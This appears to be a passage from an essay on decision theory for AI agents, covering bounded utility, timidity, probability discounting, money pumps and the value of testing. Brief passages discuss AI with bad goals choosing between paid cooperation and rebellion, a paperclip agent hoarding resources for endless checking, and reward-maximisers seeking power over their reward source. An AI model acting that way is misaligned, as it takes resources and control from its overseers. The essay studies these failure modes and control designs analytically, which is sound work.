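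That refusal is timidity, in the trilemma's terms, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent that maximises expected value is timid if and only if the value it assigns to payoffs is bounded. Suppose M is the lowest upper limit on the value of any payoff. For any drop in probability from p to q, however slight, some payoff x is worth more than M × q/p. A chance p of x is then worth more than q × M, which is the most that a chance q of any payoff can be worth, so no larger payoff makes up for the drop. Conversely, if a timid agent finds a chance p of x at least as good as a chance q of any payoff y, then y is never worth more than p/q times as much as x, so value has an upper limit.

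### The payoff scale decides the choice

The agent in the running example keeps the known option if its utility function has a scale of 100 but gambles if the scale is 100,000, even though both functions have the same upper limit.

| Scale c | Utility of the known 10 | Expected utility of a 0.001 chance of 1,000,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10/110 = 0.0909 | 0.001 × 0.9999 = 0.0010 | Known |
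| 10,000 | 0.000999 | 0.000990 | Known, barely |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 × 0.909 = 0.0009 | Untested |

The agent's choice changes at a scale of about 10,091, so a designer who knows only that its utility is bounded can't tell which option it will choose.

The scale also determines the smallest chance of a prize for which the agent would give up a sure 10. No prize has a utility above 1, so that chance equals the utility of 10. At a scale of 100 it is 1 in 11, so the agent refuses a 1-in-12 chance of a trillion, along with many other gambles that look excellent. At a scale of 100,000 it is about 1 in 10,000, which permits many gambles that look reckless in ordinary life.

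Researchers who want to build bounded preferences into AI systems have to choose such a scale. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends making AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that people could pay a system with bad goals to cooperate. It recommends *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−αx), which never rises above 0 and has a scale of 1/α. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) sets α at 0.01 per dollar, a scale of $100. Its agent should take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. If the running example is in dollars, this agent values the untested option at only 10 cents. With α at 0.00001, it would value the same option at about $100 and choose it over the known $10.

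Teaching a model the right scale is harder than teaching it to be cautious. Dhoot and colleagues wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the value of α, and trained four language models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. One, Gemma-4-31B, learned a strong preference for safe options. But on test items close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

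A designer also can't easily infer the scale from an existing model's choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts between 5 and 15. The full-size GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. They conclude that most recent models choose by expected value and often treat the amount of a good as its utility, although Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are more risk-averse. This is some evidence against a low bound, but weak evidence about bounds in general. In the same test, an agent with u(x) = x/(x+100) would be indifferent at 9.09 tokens, and one with a scale of 100,000 at 9.999. Only much larger payoffs would distinguish the second agent from one with no bound. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds,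 and they say further work should study very small chances of extreme payoffs.

### Close to the upper limit

Suppose the known option pays 1,000,000 instead of 10, and the scale c is 100. The known option then has a utility of 0.9999. An untested option that fails and pays nothing with probability f has an expected utility of at most 1 − f, however large the prize, so the agent refuses it if f is above about 0.01%. In general, if the known payoff is x, the agent refuses any untested option whose chance of failure is above c/(x + c).

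| Known payoff | Highest acceptable failure chance, scale 100 | Highest acceptable failure chance, scale 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

So the same agent can readily try untested options when it has little, but almost always stick with the known option when it has a lot. Giving the utility function a larger scale only delays this change until the agent has more.

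An agent in this position will also give up a great deal for certainty. Suppose again that the scale is 100, and that there is a 0.1% chance that the million is not there. An agent that maximises the expected payoff would give up at most 1,000 to remove that doubt. The bounded agent would give up about 909,000, because a certain 91,000 has about the same utility as a 99.9% chance of 1,000,000.

*Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an extreme form of this problem, in which an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Its utility function is bounded, with a value of 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Once the agent seems to have made them, it might still have miscounted, or its memory might be false. If it is 99.9999% sure, more checking can add at most one millionth to its expected utility. But no other action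 would add anything, so it keeps checking and converts more and more resources into equipment for checking.

The agent keeps checking because it has no other use for the resources. If each check lowers utility by 0.001 and halves the remaining doubt, an agent that starts with a 10% doubt runs six checks and stops, because the seventh would gain less than 0.0008. A deadline can also limit checking. If the goal is to have ten paperclips at noon, no check after noon can affect the result, whereas a goal of making them as soon as possible never expires. A designer who relies on a bound therefore also has to specify penalties for using resources or time limits.

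### What timidity costs

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories have several consequences that are hard to accept. One is that the best choice can depend on distant events the agent cannot affect. If value has an upper limit and the universe is already close to it, the agent can add only a trivial amount. But lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would not become trivial just because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago.

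Suppose the agent's utility depends on the total value in the universe, with u(x) = x/(x+c), and that an amount W already exists elsewhere. Adding x then increases utility in proportion to x/(x + c + W), so value elsewhere has the same effect as raising the scale c by W. In the running example, an agent with a scale of 100 keeps the known option if the rest of the universe contains nothing of value, but takes the untested one if the rest contains more than about 9,991 units. The agent would therefore need evidence about the rest of the universe to choose between two local options.

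Some dependence of this kind is reasonable for money, because a rich person can afford more risk than a poor one. It is much harder to defend when the payoffs are lives saved.

CARA is a partial exception. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The same is true if the background amount is uncertain but independent of the gamble. Dhoot and colleagues count this among CARA's advantages, because a trainer can tell which answer is correct without knowing what the agent already has. The exception fails when the background and the gamble depend on the same event, as in a case from Beckstead and Thomas. With probability p, another galaxy contains n good lives, whatever the agent does. The agent can do nothing, choose B, or choose C.

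| | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | n lives | 0 | 0 |
| B | n lives | n lives | 0 |
| C | n + N lives | 0 | 0 |

If p is a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n, then compared with doing nothing, C adds a trillion times as many lives as B, with a trillion times the probability. Yet every timid theory must deny, for some such numbers, that C is better, because B gives a slightly higher total chance that some lives exist. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 per life prefers B if n is 3,000, because C helps only when 3,000 people already exist elsewhere, and further lives then add almost nothing to the agent's utility.

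Designers could have the agent count only the difference it makes. Beckstead and Thomas note that this idea also faces objections. It may still be the best available answer for an agent with a narrow job, such as a purchasing program, which doesn't need to take other galaxies into account.

Another argument from Beckstead and Thomas concerns gambles that a timid agent should accept by almost any standard. A mechanism has a 10% chance of operating and saving 1,000 lives. An improved version is equally likely to operate, and when it does, it saves 10,000 lives with probability 99% and 999 with probability 1%. The next version saves 100,000 or 998, with the same odds. After a thousand improvements, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. A timid theory must reject one of these improvements or a similar one. An agent with u(x) = x/(x+100), where x is the number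 of lives saved, accepts the first six. It refuses the seventh, which would raise the usual number saved from one billion to ten billion, because saving one fewer life in the rare bad case lowers its expected utility by more than the extra nine billion lives would raise it.

Extreme risk aversion also appears at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the agent chooses the first bet, giving up a happy life 10⁷⁰ times as long to avoid one more second of misery.

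Some designers see this as a reason to want the bound. A person can think timidity is a mistaken theory of value and still want a powerful machine to be timid. Dhoot and colleagues use a test item in which an agent with $70,000 must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if the bet fails. The second option has an expected gain about 47 times as large, but the correct answer for their CARA agent is the first. This would be poor financial advice, but in their setting the smaller, likelier gain represents payment for cooperating with people, and the larger one represents rebellion.

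A timid agent may also accept some long shots that most people would refuse. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas call *Lingering doubt*, people in a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they cannot rule out a conspiracy that hid centuries of horror. Suppose the world's total value is 1,000,000 if the records are right and 100 if they are false, and the chance of a conspiracy is one in a million. With a scale of 100, an act that adds 1 unit only if there was a conspiracy has about 2.5 times the expected utility of one that adds 10 units only if there was not. The agent would therefore give up a larger, almost certain benefit to living people in order to act on a theory it considers almost certainly false.

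The utility function must have a lower limit as well as an upper one for every expectation to exist, and the lower limit is harder to defend. Another year of misery does not seem to matter any less after many earlier ones. If the agent treats losses as the mirror image of gains, with a scale of 100, it will risk a loss of any size for a chance just above 0.01% of avoiding a certain loss of 1,000,000.

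CARA has an upper limit but no lower limit, so vast possible losses can dominate the agent's choices even though vast possible gains can't. With α at 0.01, the agent would accept a certain loss of $500 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,900. If the agent's possible losses are heavy-tailed, its expected utility is minus infinity, because e^(αx) grows faster than the probability of a loss above x shrinks.

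### An agent unsure of its own values

A designer might accept these costs, give the agent a bounded function, and still end up with a reckless agent. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can happen when the agent is uncertain which theory of value is right. They assume that each theory the agent takes seriously ranks gambles by the expected value of that theory's utility function, and that the agent's own preferences also follow expected utility. They add a *Pareto assumption*. If every theory in which the agent has some credence ranks gamble A at least as high as gamble B, the agent does too, and if at least one of them also ranks A strictly higher, the agent prefers A.

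A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved about combining the preferences of different people then applies to combining theories. The agent's utility function has to be a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If one of the functions in the sum has no upper limit, the sum has none either, apart from exceptional cases in which theories cancel each other out. An agent with any credence in a reckless theory is therefore reckless. The argument works whatever the weights are, so it doesn't require a way to compare units of value between theories, which is an unsolved problem.

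The same reasoning applies to an agent that has learned its utility function from data and is unsure it learned the right one. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.999999 to x/(x+100) and a weight of 0.000001 to the payoff x itself. In the running example, it chooses the known option, as the designer hoped, because that option scores 0.0909 and the untested one scores 0.0020. But if the prize rises above about 90 million, still with a probability of 0.001, the agent gambles. At any smaller positive probability, a large enough prize has the same effect. The unbounded function barely affects everyday choices, so ordinary tests would probably not reveal it.

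An agent that is unsure of its utility function can have an unbounded average utility even if every candidate function is bounded. Suppose the agent is certain that its utility equals the payoff up to some limit, but unsure what the limit is. It gives probability 1/2 to a limit of 2, 1/4 to a limit of 4, 1/8 to a limit of 8, and so on. Its average utility is 2 for a payoff of 2, 3 for a payoff of 4 and 4 for a payoff of 8. Each further doubling of the payoff adds 1, so the average grows without bound, and the agent's uncertainty about its own values brings back the St Petersburg problem.

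Beckstead and Thomas mention ways to resist the conclusion. The agent could follow only the theory it considers most probable, a policy Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014 as "My Favourite Theory". This policy rejects the Pareto assumption and ignores every other theory, even one the agent considers almost as likely. One could also deny, as Brian Weatherson might, that there are any interesting rules about how preferences should reflect this kind of uncertainty, but that is little help to someone who has to program the agent.

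For an artificial agent, the practical remedy is to bound each candidate utility function, with the same limits for all of them, before averaging. This works, but the designer who does it is overruling the reckless theory, because the bounded function ranks sure outcomes in the same order but no longer ranks gambles as the original theory did. The designer therefore has to be confident that timidity is acceptable, and can't leave that question to the agent's uncertainty.

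### Conditions for an optimal policy

Even with a bounded utility function, an agent that acts over an unlimited time may have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine what else such an agent needs to have one. They start from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that has a Solomonoff-like prior and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. They replace the reward with a utility function over whole histories of actions and perceptions, partly because an agent that maximises a reward signal may seek power over whatever supplies it.

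The definition requires finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, and a utility function that is continuous and never negative. A utility function is *continuous* here if, along any infinite history, the difference that future events can make to utility approaches zero. Under these conditions an optimal policy exists.

Continuity implies that utility is bounded. Suppose it had no upper limit. There are only finitely many ways to continue at each step, so utility must still be unbounded after at least one of them. Always following such a continuation produces an infinite history with some finite utility. Other histories match it for arbitrarily many steps but have far higher utilities, so the function isn't continuous. For example, if utility is the number of successes before the first failure, it can still rise by any amount after a run of successes, however long. The conditions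 therefore exclude the functions to which de Blanc's theorem applies.

However, a bounded utility function need not be continuous. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can act once, at any time t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t, and gets nothing if it never acts. No reward exceeds 1, but waiting one more step is always better, so there is no optimal policy. The goal of making ten paperclips at some point is similarly discontinuous, because after any period without paperclips, later events still determine whether the goal is met. Requiring the paperclips within 100 steps would make the goal continuous.

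Some of the environments AIXI considers stop producing predictions after finitely many steps. If we interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, the utility function must also cover histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. In that case they value a policy by a *Choquet integral*, which for bounded utilities equals the policy's expected utility under the worst way of filling in the missing predictions.

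The two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step. If ending means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the missing steps are instead unknown, and the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst case is a reward of 1 at each of them. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk.

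## The case for ignoring very small probabilities

An agent can turn down the devil's last ticket because it almost certainly won't work, without putting any limit on the value of a long life. Such an agent treats any sufficiently small probability as zero and leaves its utility function unchanged instead of bounding it.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who thought that very improbable cases should count for nothing, however much they add to the expectation. Its main modern defenders are the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility are highly likely to end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". He concludes that they should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached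 to them. Smith, as Kosonen reports, holds only that an agent is permitted to do this, and his threshold may not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, such as the untested option in the running example.

One of Monton's cases is *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. However unlikely this seems, a reckless agent pays if the promise is large enough, while an agent that treats the probability as zero keeps its money.

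Pruss (2023) finds further support in the shortened St Petersburg game. The thousand-flip version has an expected payoff of 1,000, but a player who pays 900 to enter loses money 511 times in 512. This expected payoff is finite, so the odd result can't be due to an infinite expectation.

People often defend expected utility on the grounds that an agent that repeats a gamble many times will probably average close to its expected payoff. Kosonen replies that this depends on which gambles the agent will actually face. An agent that could take the untested option 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of winning at least one million. But if the chance of winning were one in a trillion, an agent that tried a million times would still have a 99.9999% chance of getting nothing. Declining all gambles of that kind will almost certainly turn out best.

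### Where the threshold goes

With a threshold of 0.002, the agent in the running example ignores the 0.001 chance of 1,000,000. The untested option is then worth 0, so the agent chooses the known option. It also won't give up any payoff to run a test, because the chance of a positive result is below the threshold too.

The table shows what happens as the chance of the large payoff rises. The last column uses a version that trims both ends of the distribution.

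| Chance of 1,000,000 | Expected payoff | Value if the agent ignores outcomes below 0.002 | Value if it cuts 0.002 from each tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0019 | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0021 | 2,100 | 2,100 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 8,030 |

In the third column, a rise of 0.0002 in probability takes the untested option from worthless to 210 times as good as the known one. Someone could exploit this by overcharging the agent for a small increase in probability. If the agent holds a ticket with a 0.001999 chance of winning, it values an increase to 0.002 at 2,000, although the increase adds only 1 to the expected payoff. Kosonen does not consider this the most worrying problem, since the agent at least gets something for its money. Monton discusses reducing probabilities just above the threshold, but a large enough payoff offsets the reduction.

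Every threshold proposed in this debate is below 0.002. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks each person may choose their own threshold within reason. An agent with any of these thresholds counts the 0.001 chance in full and takes the untested option.

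A low threshold also leaves much of the recklessness in place. An agent with Monton's threshold accepts more than 35,000 of the devil's trades before it stops, and by then it will almost certainly die that night. With a threshold of 0.002, it stops after 6,211. Both agents are timid in the trilemma's sense, and both still seem to stop in the wrong place. Kosonen thinks no threshold would rule out all and only the objectionable gambles, although a vague threshold might make the problem less severe.

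Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a different justification, arguing that evidence is often too imprecise to support a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, and that this can be a good reason to round the probability to zero. This fits the running example fairly well, because the 0.001 is only an estimate or a claim, and the agent may be unable to distinguish it from a much smaller probability. The argument doesn't apply to a lottery or a series of coin flips, where the agent knows the tiny probability exactly.

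### Outcomes, states and tails

The simplest version, which Kosonen calls *Naive Discounting*, sets a probability threshold for single outcomes. The agent assumes that no outcome below the threshold will occur, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and maximises expected utility. With a threshold of 0.002, the agent counts only the first eight prizes of the St Petersburg gamble and values it at about 8.

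But almost any prospect can be divided into outcomes that each have a probability below the threshold. Suppose the untested option has a 0.01 chance of a payoff of about a million, with the exact amount equally likely to be any whole number from 1,000,001 to 1,000,010. Each amount has a probability of 0.001, so the agent ignores all ten and takes the known option's payoff of 10. Treating outcomes with the same utility as one outcome would stop the agent from splitting a payoff by irrelevant details, such as the weather, but it would not help here because the ten payoffs differ in utility.

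Naive Discounting also makes the agent indifferent between getting nothing and getting a free ticket with a 0.001 chance of winning a million. The agent could use ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that it would still sometimes choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Her example uses a threshold of 0.03 and a random number from 1 to 100.

| | Numbers 1–49 | Number 50 | Number 51 | Numbers 52–100 | Value after discounting |
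|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 | about 5.05 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 | 5 |

B is at least as good as A whatever number comes up, and better on 50. But the agent ignores the $100 prizes in both options. That leaves A with the higher chance of $10, so the agent chooses A.

An agent that ignores improbable states of the world, rather than improbable outcomes, avoids this mistake but makes others. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the agent's choice then depends on how one describes the world, and that the agent treats a small risk and a far smaller one alike. Kosonen adds that if the agent divides the states again for each pair of options, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

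Cutting the tails works better. In *Tail Discounting*, a version Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, the agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and rescales the rest. The cut depends on the chance of getting *at least* a certain amount, so splitting a payoff into ten similar ones makes almost no difference. In the example above, the agent removes the two highest amounts, keeps a 0.008 chance of about a million, and values the option at about 8,030. If it also breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, it chooses B over A in the table. Its valuation of the untested option also rises continuously from zero once the chance passes 0.002. I think this is the only version worth giving to an artificial agent, but two further problems apply to it too.

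### Many small risks

An agent that ignores a 0.001 risk of disaster each time it acts will probably meet the disaster within a thousand actions. In reply to a related objection, Smith and Monton argue that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This is sensible for one agent repeating one kind of action, if it can tell which choices belong together.

Ignoring very small probabilities is harder to justify when the choices belong to different agents. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth. Suppose there are 5,000 defence systems, each with an independent 0.001 chance of stopping it. If every operator fires, the chance of stopping the asteroid is above 99%, but if every operator ignores its own chance, nobody fires. The operators could consider what they can achieve as a group, but then a lone operator should do nothing while an identical operator with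 4,999 distant colleagues should fire, even though the second operator's shot is less likely to make the difference.

Some philosophers call the view that agents should ignore very small probabilities Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. The view needs a procedure for separating the small probabilities an agent should ignore from those it should not. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any such procedure leads either to choices as reckless as those expected utility recommends or to circular preferences.

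### The Independence money pump

Kosonen's most serious objection is that agents who ignore small probabilities are open to a *money pump*, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. They are open to it because they violate the axiom of *Independence*, which requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same in both cases. (The Dominance principle in the earlier argument about X∞ extends this idea to infinitely many replacements.) The violation arises because combining gambles makes the probabilities in them smaller, which can push one below the threshold where the agent ignores it.

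Her pump can be adapted to the running example by keeping the threshold at 0.002 and raising the chance of the million to 0.003. The agent then prefers the untested option to the known 10. But if it receives its chosen option only when a fair coin lands heads, the chance of the million falls to 0.0015. The agent ignores a chance that small, so it prefers a 50% chance of 10.

The pump then works as follows.

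1. The agent starts with a ticket that pays the known 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.
2. Before the flip, a trader announces that if the coin lands heads, the agent may swap the 10 for the untested option. For a fee of 1, the trader will withdraw this offer.
3. The agent looks ahead and sees that after heads it would accept the swap, because a 0.003 chance is above the threshold.
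4. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to holding a 0.0015 chance of a million, which the agent now values at 0. Paying leaves it with a ticket worth 4, so it pays.

| Plan | If heads | If tails | Value before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Refuse the fee, then swap | 0.003 chance of 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse the fee, then keep the 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The agent ends up with 1 less than the last plan would have given it, however the coin lands. The result is the same if the agent ignores the tails of the distribution instead of single outcomes.

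One might reply that the last plan was never available, since the agent knew it would swap. Kosonen answers that this is no defence, because the pump is meant to show what is wrong with the preferences that made the plan unavailable. A better reply is that the agent should resolve in advance to keep the 10 and then keep it. That works here, and the agent gives up little, but Kosonen shows that the same policy is disastrous when the gamble involves losses.

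In her example, the agent's threshold for ignoring probabilities is 0.02. With probability 0.98 the agent receives $1. Otherwise it must choose between getting nothing and a gamble with equal chances of winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. Beforehand, the loss has a probability of only 0.01, so the agent ignores it and plans to gamble, because that raises its chance of getting $1 from 0.98 to 0.99. If the choice arises, an agent that sticks to its plan accepts an even chance of losing $1,000,000 to get an even chance of winning $1. The same reasoning holds however large the loss is. Even an agent that cannot bind itself to a plan would lock in the gamble beforehand if someone gave it the chance.

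*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) concludes that the pump makes discounting small probabilities less plausible. Agents with unbounded utility are also vulnerable to money pumps, but those require gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The pump against discounting requires a coin, a trader and two decisions, a situation an automated purchasing agent could easily encounter.

### Avoiding only dominated options

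Tarsney proposes a weaker rule that doesn't need a threshold. An agent must not choose an option if another *stochastically dominates* it, meaning that the other is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The agent may choose any of the remaining options.

When the running example is considered on its own, the rule lets the agent choose either option. The known option gives a better chance of at least 10 and the untested option gives a better chance of at least 1,000,000, so neither dominates. But the rule would also let the agent keep the 10 if the chance of the million were 0.999, which seems far too permissive.

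Background uncertainty changes this. Suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world, most of which is a background it cannot affect and does not know. The known option raises the total past a given level if the background is no more than 10 below that level. The untested option does so with probability 0.001 if the background is no more than 1,000,000 below it. The untested option therefore dominates if, for every level, the background is at least 1,000 times as likely to be within 1,000,000 below it as within 10 below it. This can hold if the agent's uncertainty about the background is wide enough, and Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley relies on the same effect.

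For example, suppose the background is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance that its size exceeds x is e^(−x/s), where s measures how uncertain the agent is. The table gives the smallest s at which each gamble dominates a sure 10.

| Gamble | Smallest s |
|---|---|
| 0.999 chance of 1,000,000 | about 1.45 |
| 0.5 chance of 1,000,000 | about 14 |
| 0.001 chance of 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
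| One-in-a-trillion chance of 100 trillion | about 10 trillion |

All four gambles have a higher expected payoff than the known option. An agent with s at 100,000 must take any of the first three over the sure 10, as it would if it maximised expected value, but it may decline the last. So Tarsney's rule gives roughly the pattern that Monton wanted, and the agent's uncertainty determines which gambles it must take.

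The result depends on the shape of the background as well as its width. If the background follows a normal distribution, its lower tail thins out too quickly for the untested option to dominate, however wide the distribution is. The same is true if the background has a fixed minimum. A purchasing program that counts only its own results has no background, so it could turn down a 99.9% chance of a million. Where neither option dominates, the rule permits the long shot as well as the known option, so a designer who wants the agent to decline long shots has to add an instruction.

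## The case for testing an option before relying on it

An agent that bounds its utility or ignores small probabilities still relies on figures it has not checked. If it tests the unknown option first, it can find out whether that option yields the million before giving up the known 10. How much the test is worth depends on which option the agent would have chosen without it.

### The price of a test

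Suppose the test is free and always right. The agent takes the untested option only if the test reveals 1,000,000, so its expected payoff is

0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 10 = 1,009.99

Without a test, an agent that maximises expected payoff takes the untested option, which is worth 1,000. The test therefore adds 9.99, and the agent should pay up to that amount for it. The *value of information* is this difference between the expected utility of choosing after seeing the evidence and the expected utility of choosing now. The test lets the agent keep the 10 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 in which the untested option would have paid nothing, but it doesn't change the chance of getting the million.

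An agent with the bounded utility function u(x) = x/(x + 100) would keep the known option if it couldn't run a test. For this agent, the test offers a small chance of something better than 10. If the price k comes out of the payoff, the highest price it should pay solves

0.001 × u(1,000,000 − k) + 0.999 × u(10 − k) = u(10)

The solution is about 0.11. The table compares agents that differ only in how they value payoffs.

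| Agent | Choice without a test | Highest price for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the expected payoff | Untested | 9.99 |
| Bounded utility, scale 100 | Known | about 0.11 |
| Bounded utility, scale 1,000 | Known | about 1.01 |
| Bounded utility, scale 100,000 | Untested | just under 10 |
| Ignores probabilities below 0.002 | Known | 0 |

If the test reduces the payoff by 2, the agents with scales of 100 and 1,000 should keep the known option and will never learn what the untested one was worth. A designer who tells an agent to test first still has to decide how the agent values large payoffs, because that determines which tests it will run.

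The price an agent is willing to pay for the test also depends on its probabilities. Suppose it believes the chance of the million is one in a thousand and pays 9 for the test. If the true chance is one in a million, the test is worth only about 1, so the agent has overpaid, but it has still avoided giving up 10 for an option worth 1.

### Good's theorem

The general argument for testing comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and finds another early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

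By Good's theorem, making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility if the agent maximises expected utility and updates by *conditionalization*. An agent that updates this way responds to learning something by giving each claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the assumption that what it learned was true.

The test doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose it is always positive when the million is there, but is also positive 1% of the time when it isn't.

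| Report | Probability | Expected payoff of known option | Expected payoff of untested option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.01099 | 10 | about 90,992 |
| Failure | 0.98901 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that ignores the report has to use the same column in both rows, so it averages either 10 or 1,000, depending on the column. An agent that waits for the report can use the better column in each row, which raises its average to about 1,009.89. Its average can't be lower than that of either fixed choice, because it could still make that choice in every row. This proof works for any finite number of options and reports. The test adds nothing if no report would change the agent's choice.

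A report of success from this test is still wrong about ten times in eleven, so an agent that acts on it usually ends up with nothing. The theorem covers only the average over all the reports the agent might receive, weighted by the agent's own probabilities.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow set out the proof for finitely many possible worlds and stress that the observation must be free. This means that it takes no money or time, rules out no other opportunities, and does not affect any event on which the success of the options depends. A crash test that destroys the only prototype fails the last condition. Agents that do not meet the theorem's other conditions may even pay to avoid evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* examines this possibility for agents with imprecise beliefs.

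### Which options to test first

An agent with many untested options has to decide which to test and when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem in which a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown payoff. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probability distribution of the payoff inside. She opens boxes one at a time and can stop whenever she likes, keeping either the best payoff she has found or a fallback, such as the known option.

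The solution gives each box a *reservation price* z. If opening boxes takes no time, z is the number that satisfies

E[max(X − z, 0)] = cost

where X is the payoff in the box. The left side is the average amount by which the payoff exceeds z, with shortfalls counted as 0. If Pandora already had a payoff of z, opening this one box would on average just repay its cost. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, then the next highest, and stop when her best payoff exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

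If a box yields R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is R − cost/p. In the running example, with a test that costs 1, the reservation price is 1,000,000 − 1/0.001 = 999,000, so the test would be worth running even if the known option yielded 900,000.

The reservation price depends only on payoffs above z, so the rule favours long shots. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7, yet the company should develop omega first. The expected value is 56.3 if it starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company can stop and avoid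 the cost of alpha. If it starts with alpha and saves only 55, it will want to try omega as well.

This ordering depends on being able to continue, so a company that could develop only one of the two should choose alpha. Weitzman also assumes that the payoffs are independent and that the searcher isn't risk-averse. If opening one box reveals something about the others, the best policy can become very complicated.

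His formula also covers dangerous tests, where an accident could end the search and wipe out every payoff. If the test in the running example has a 0.1% chance of such an accident, the reservation price falls from 999,000 to about 499,000. With a 1% chance, it falls to about 90,000. An agent with a known payoff of 10 would still choose the test, because it has so little to lose. In the formula, an accident leaves the agent with nothing, so the formula would understate the danger if an accident could cause a large loss.

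A box that contains a St Petersburg gamble has no finite reservation price. For any z, every prize above 2z exceeds z by more than half the prize. A prize of 2ⁿ has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each of these prizes adds more than 1/2 to the left side of the equation. Because there are infinitely many such prizes, the left side is infinite for every z and cannot equal any cost. Weitzman's proof that a reservation price exists requires the left side to fall to 0 as z rises, which happens only if the expected payoff is finite. Pandora would therefore pay any finite amount to open a St Petersburg box, however much she already had.

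A shortened game has a reservation price, but that price grows exponentially with the maximum number of flips. Suppose Pandora has an unlimited supply of boxes, each costing 1 to open and containing a game of at most n flips. For n of at least 2, each box's reservation price is 2ⁿ/3, so she stops only when she finds one of the two largest prizes.

| Most flips | Expected payoff of one box | Reservation price | Average number of boxes she opens |
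|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 341 | about 341 |
| 20 | 20 | about 350,000 | about 350,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3.6 × 10³⁰⁰ | about 3.6 × 10³⁰⁰ |
| No limit | Infinite | None | She never stops |

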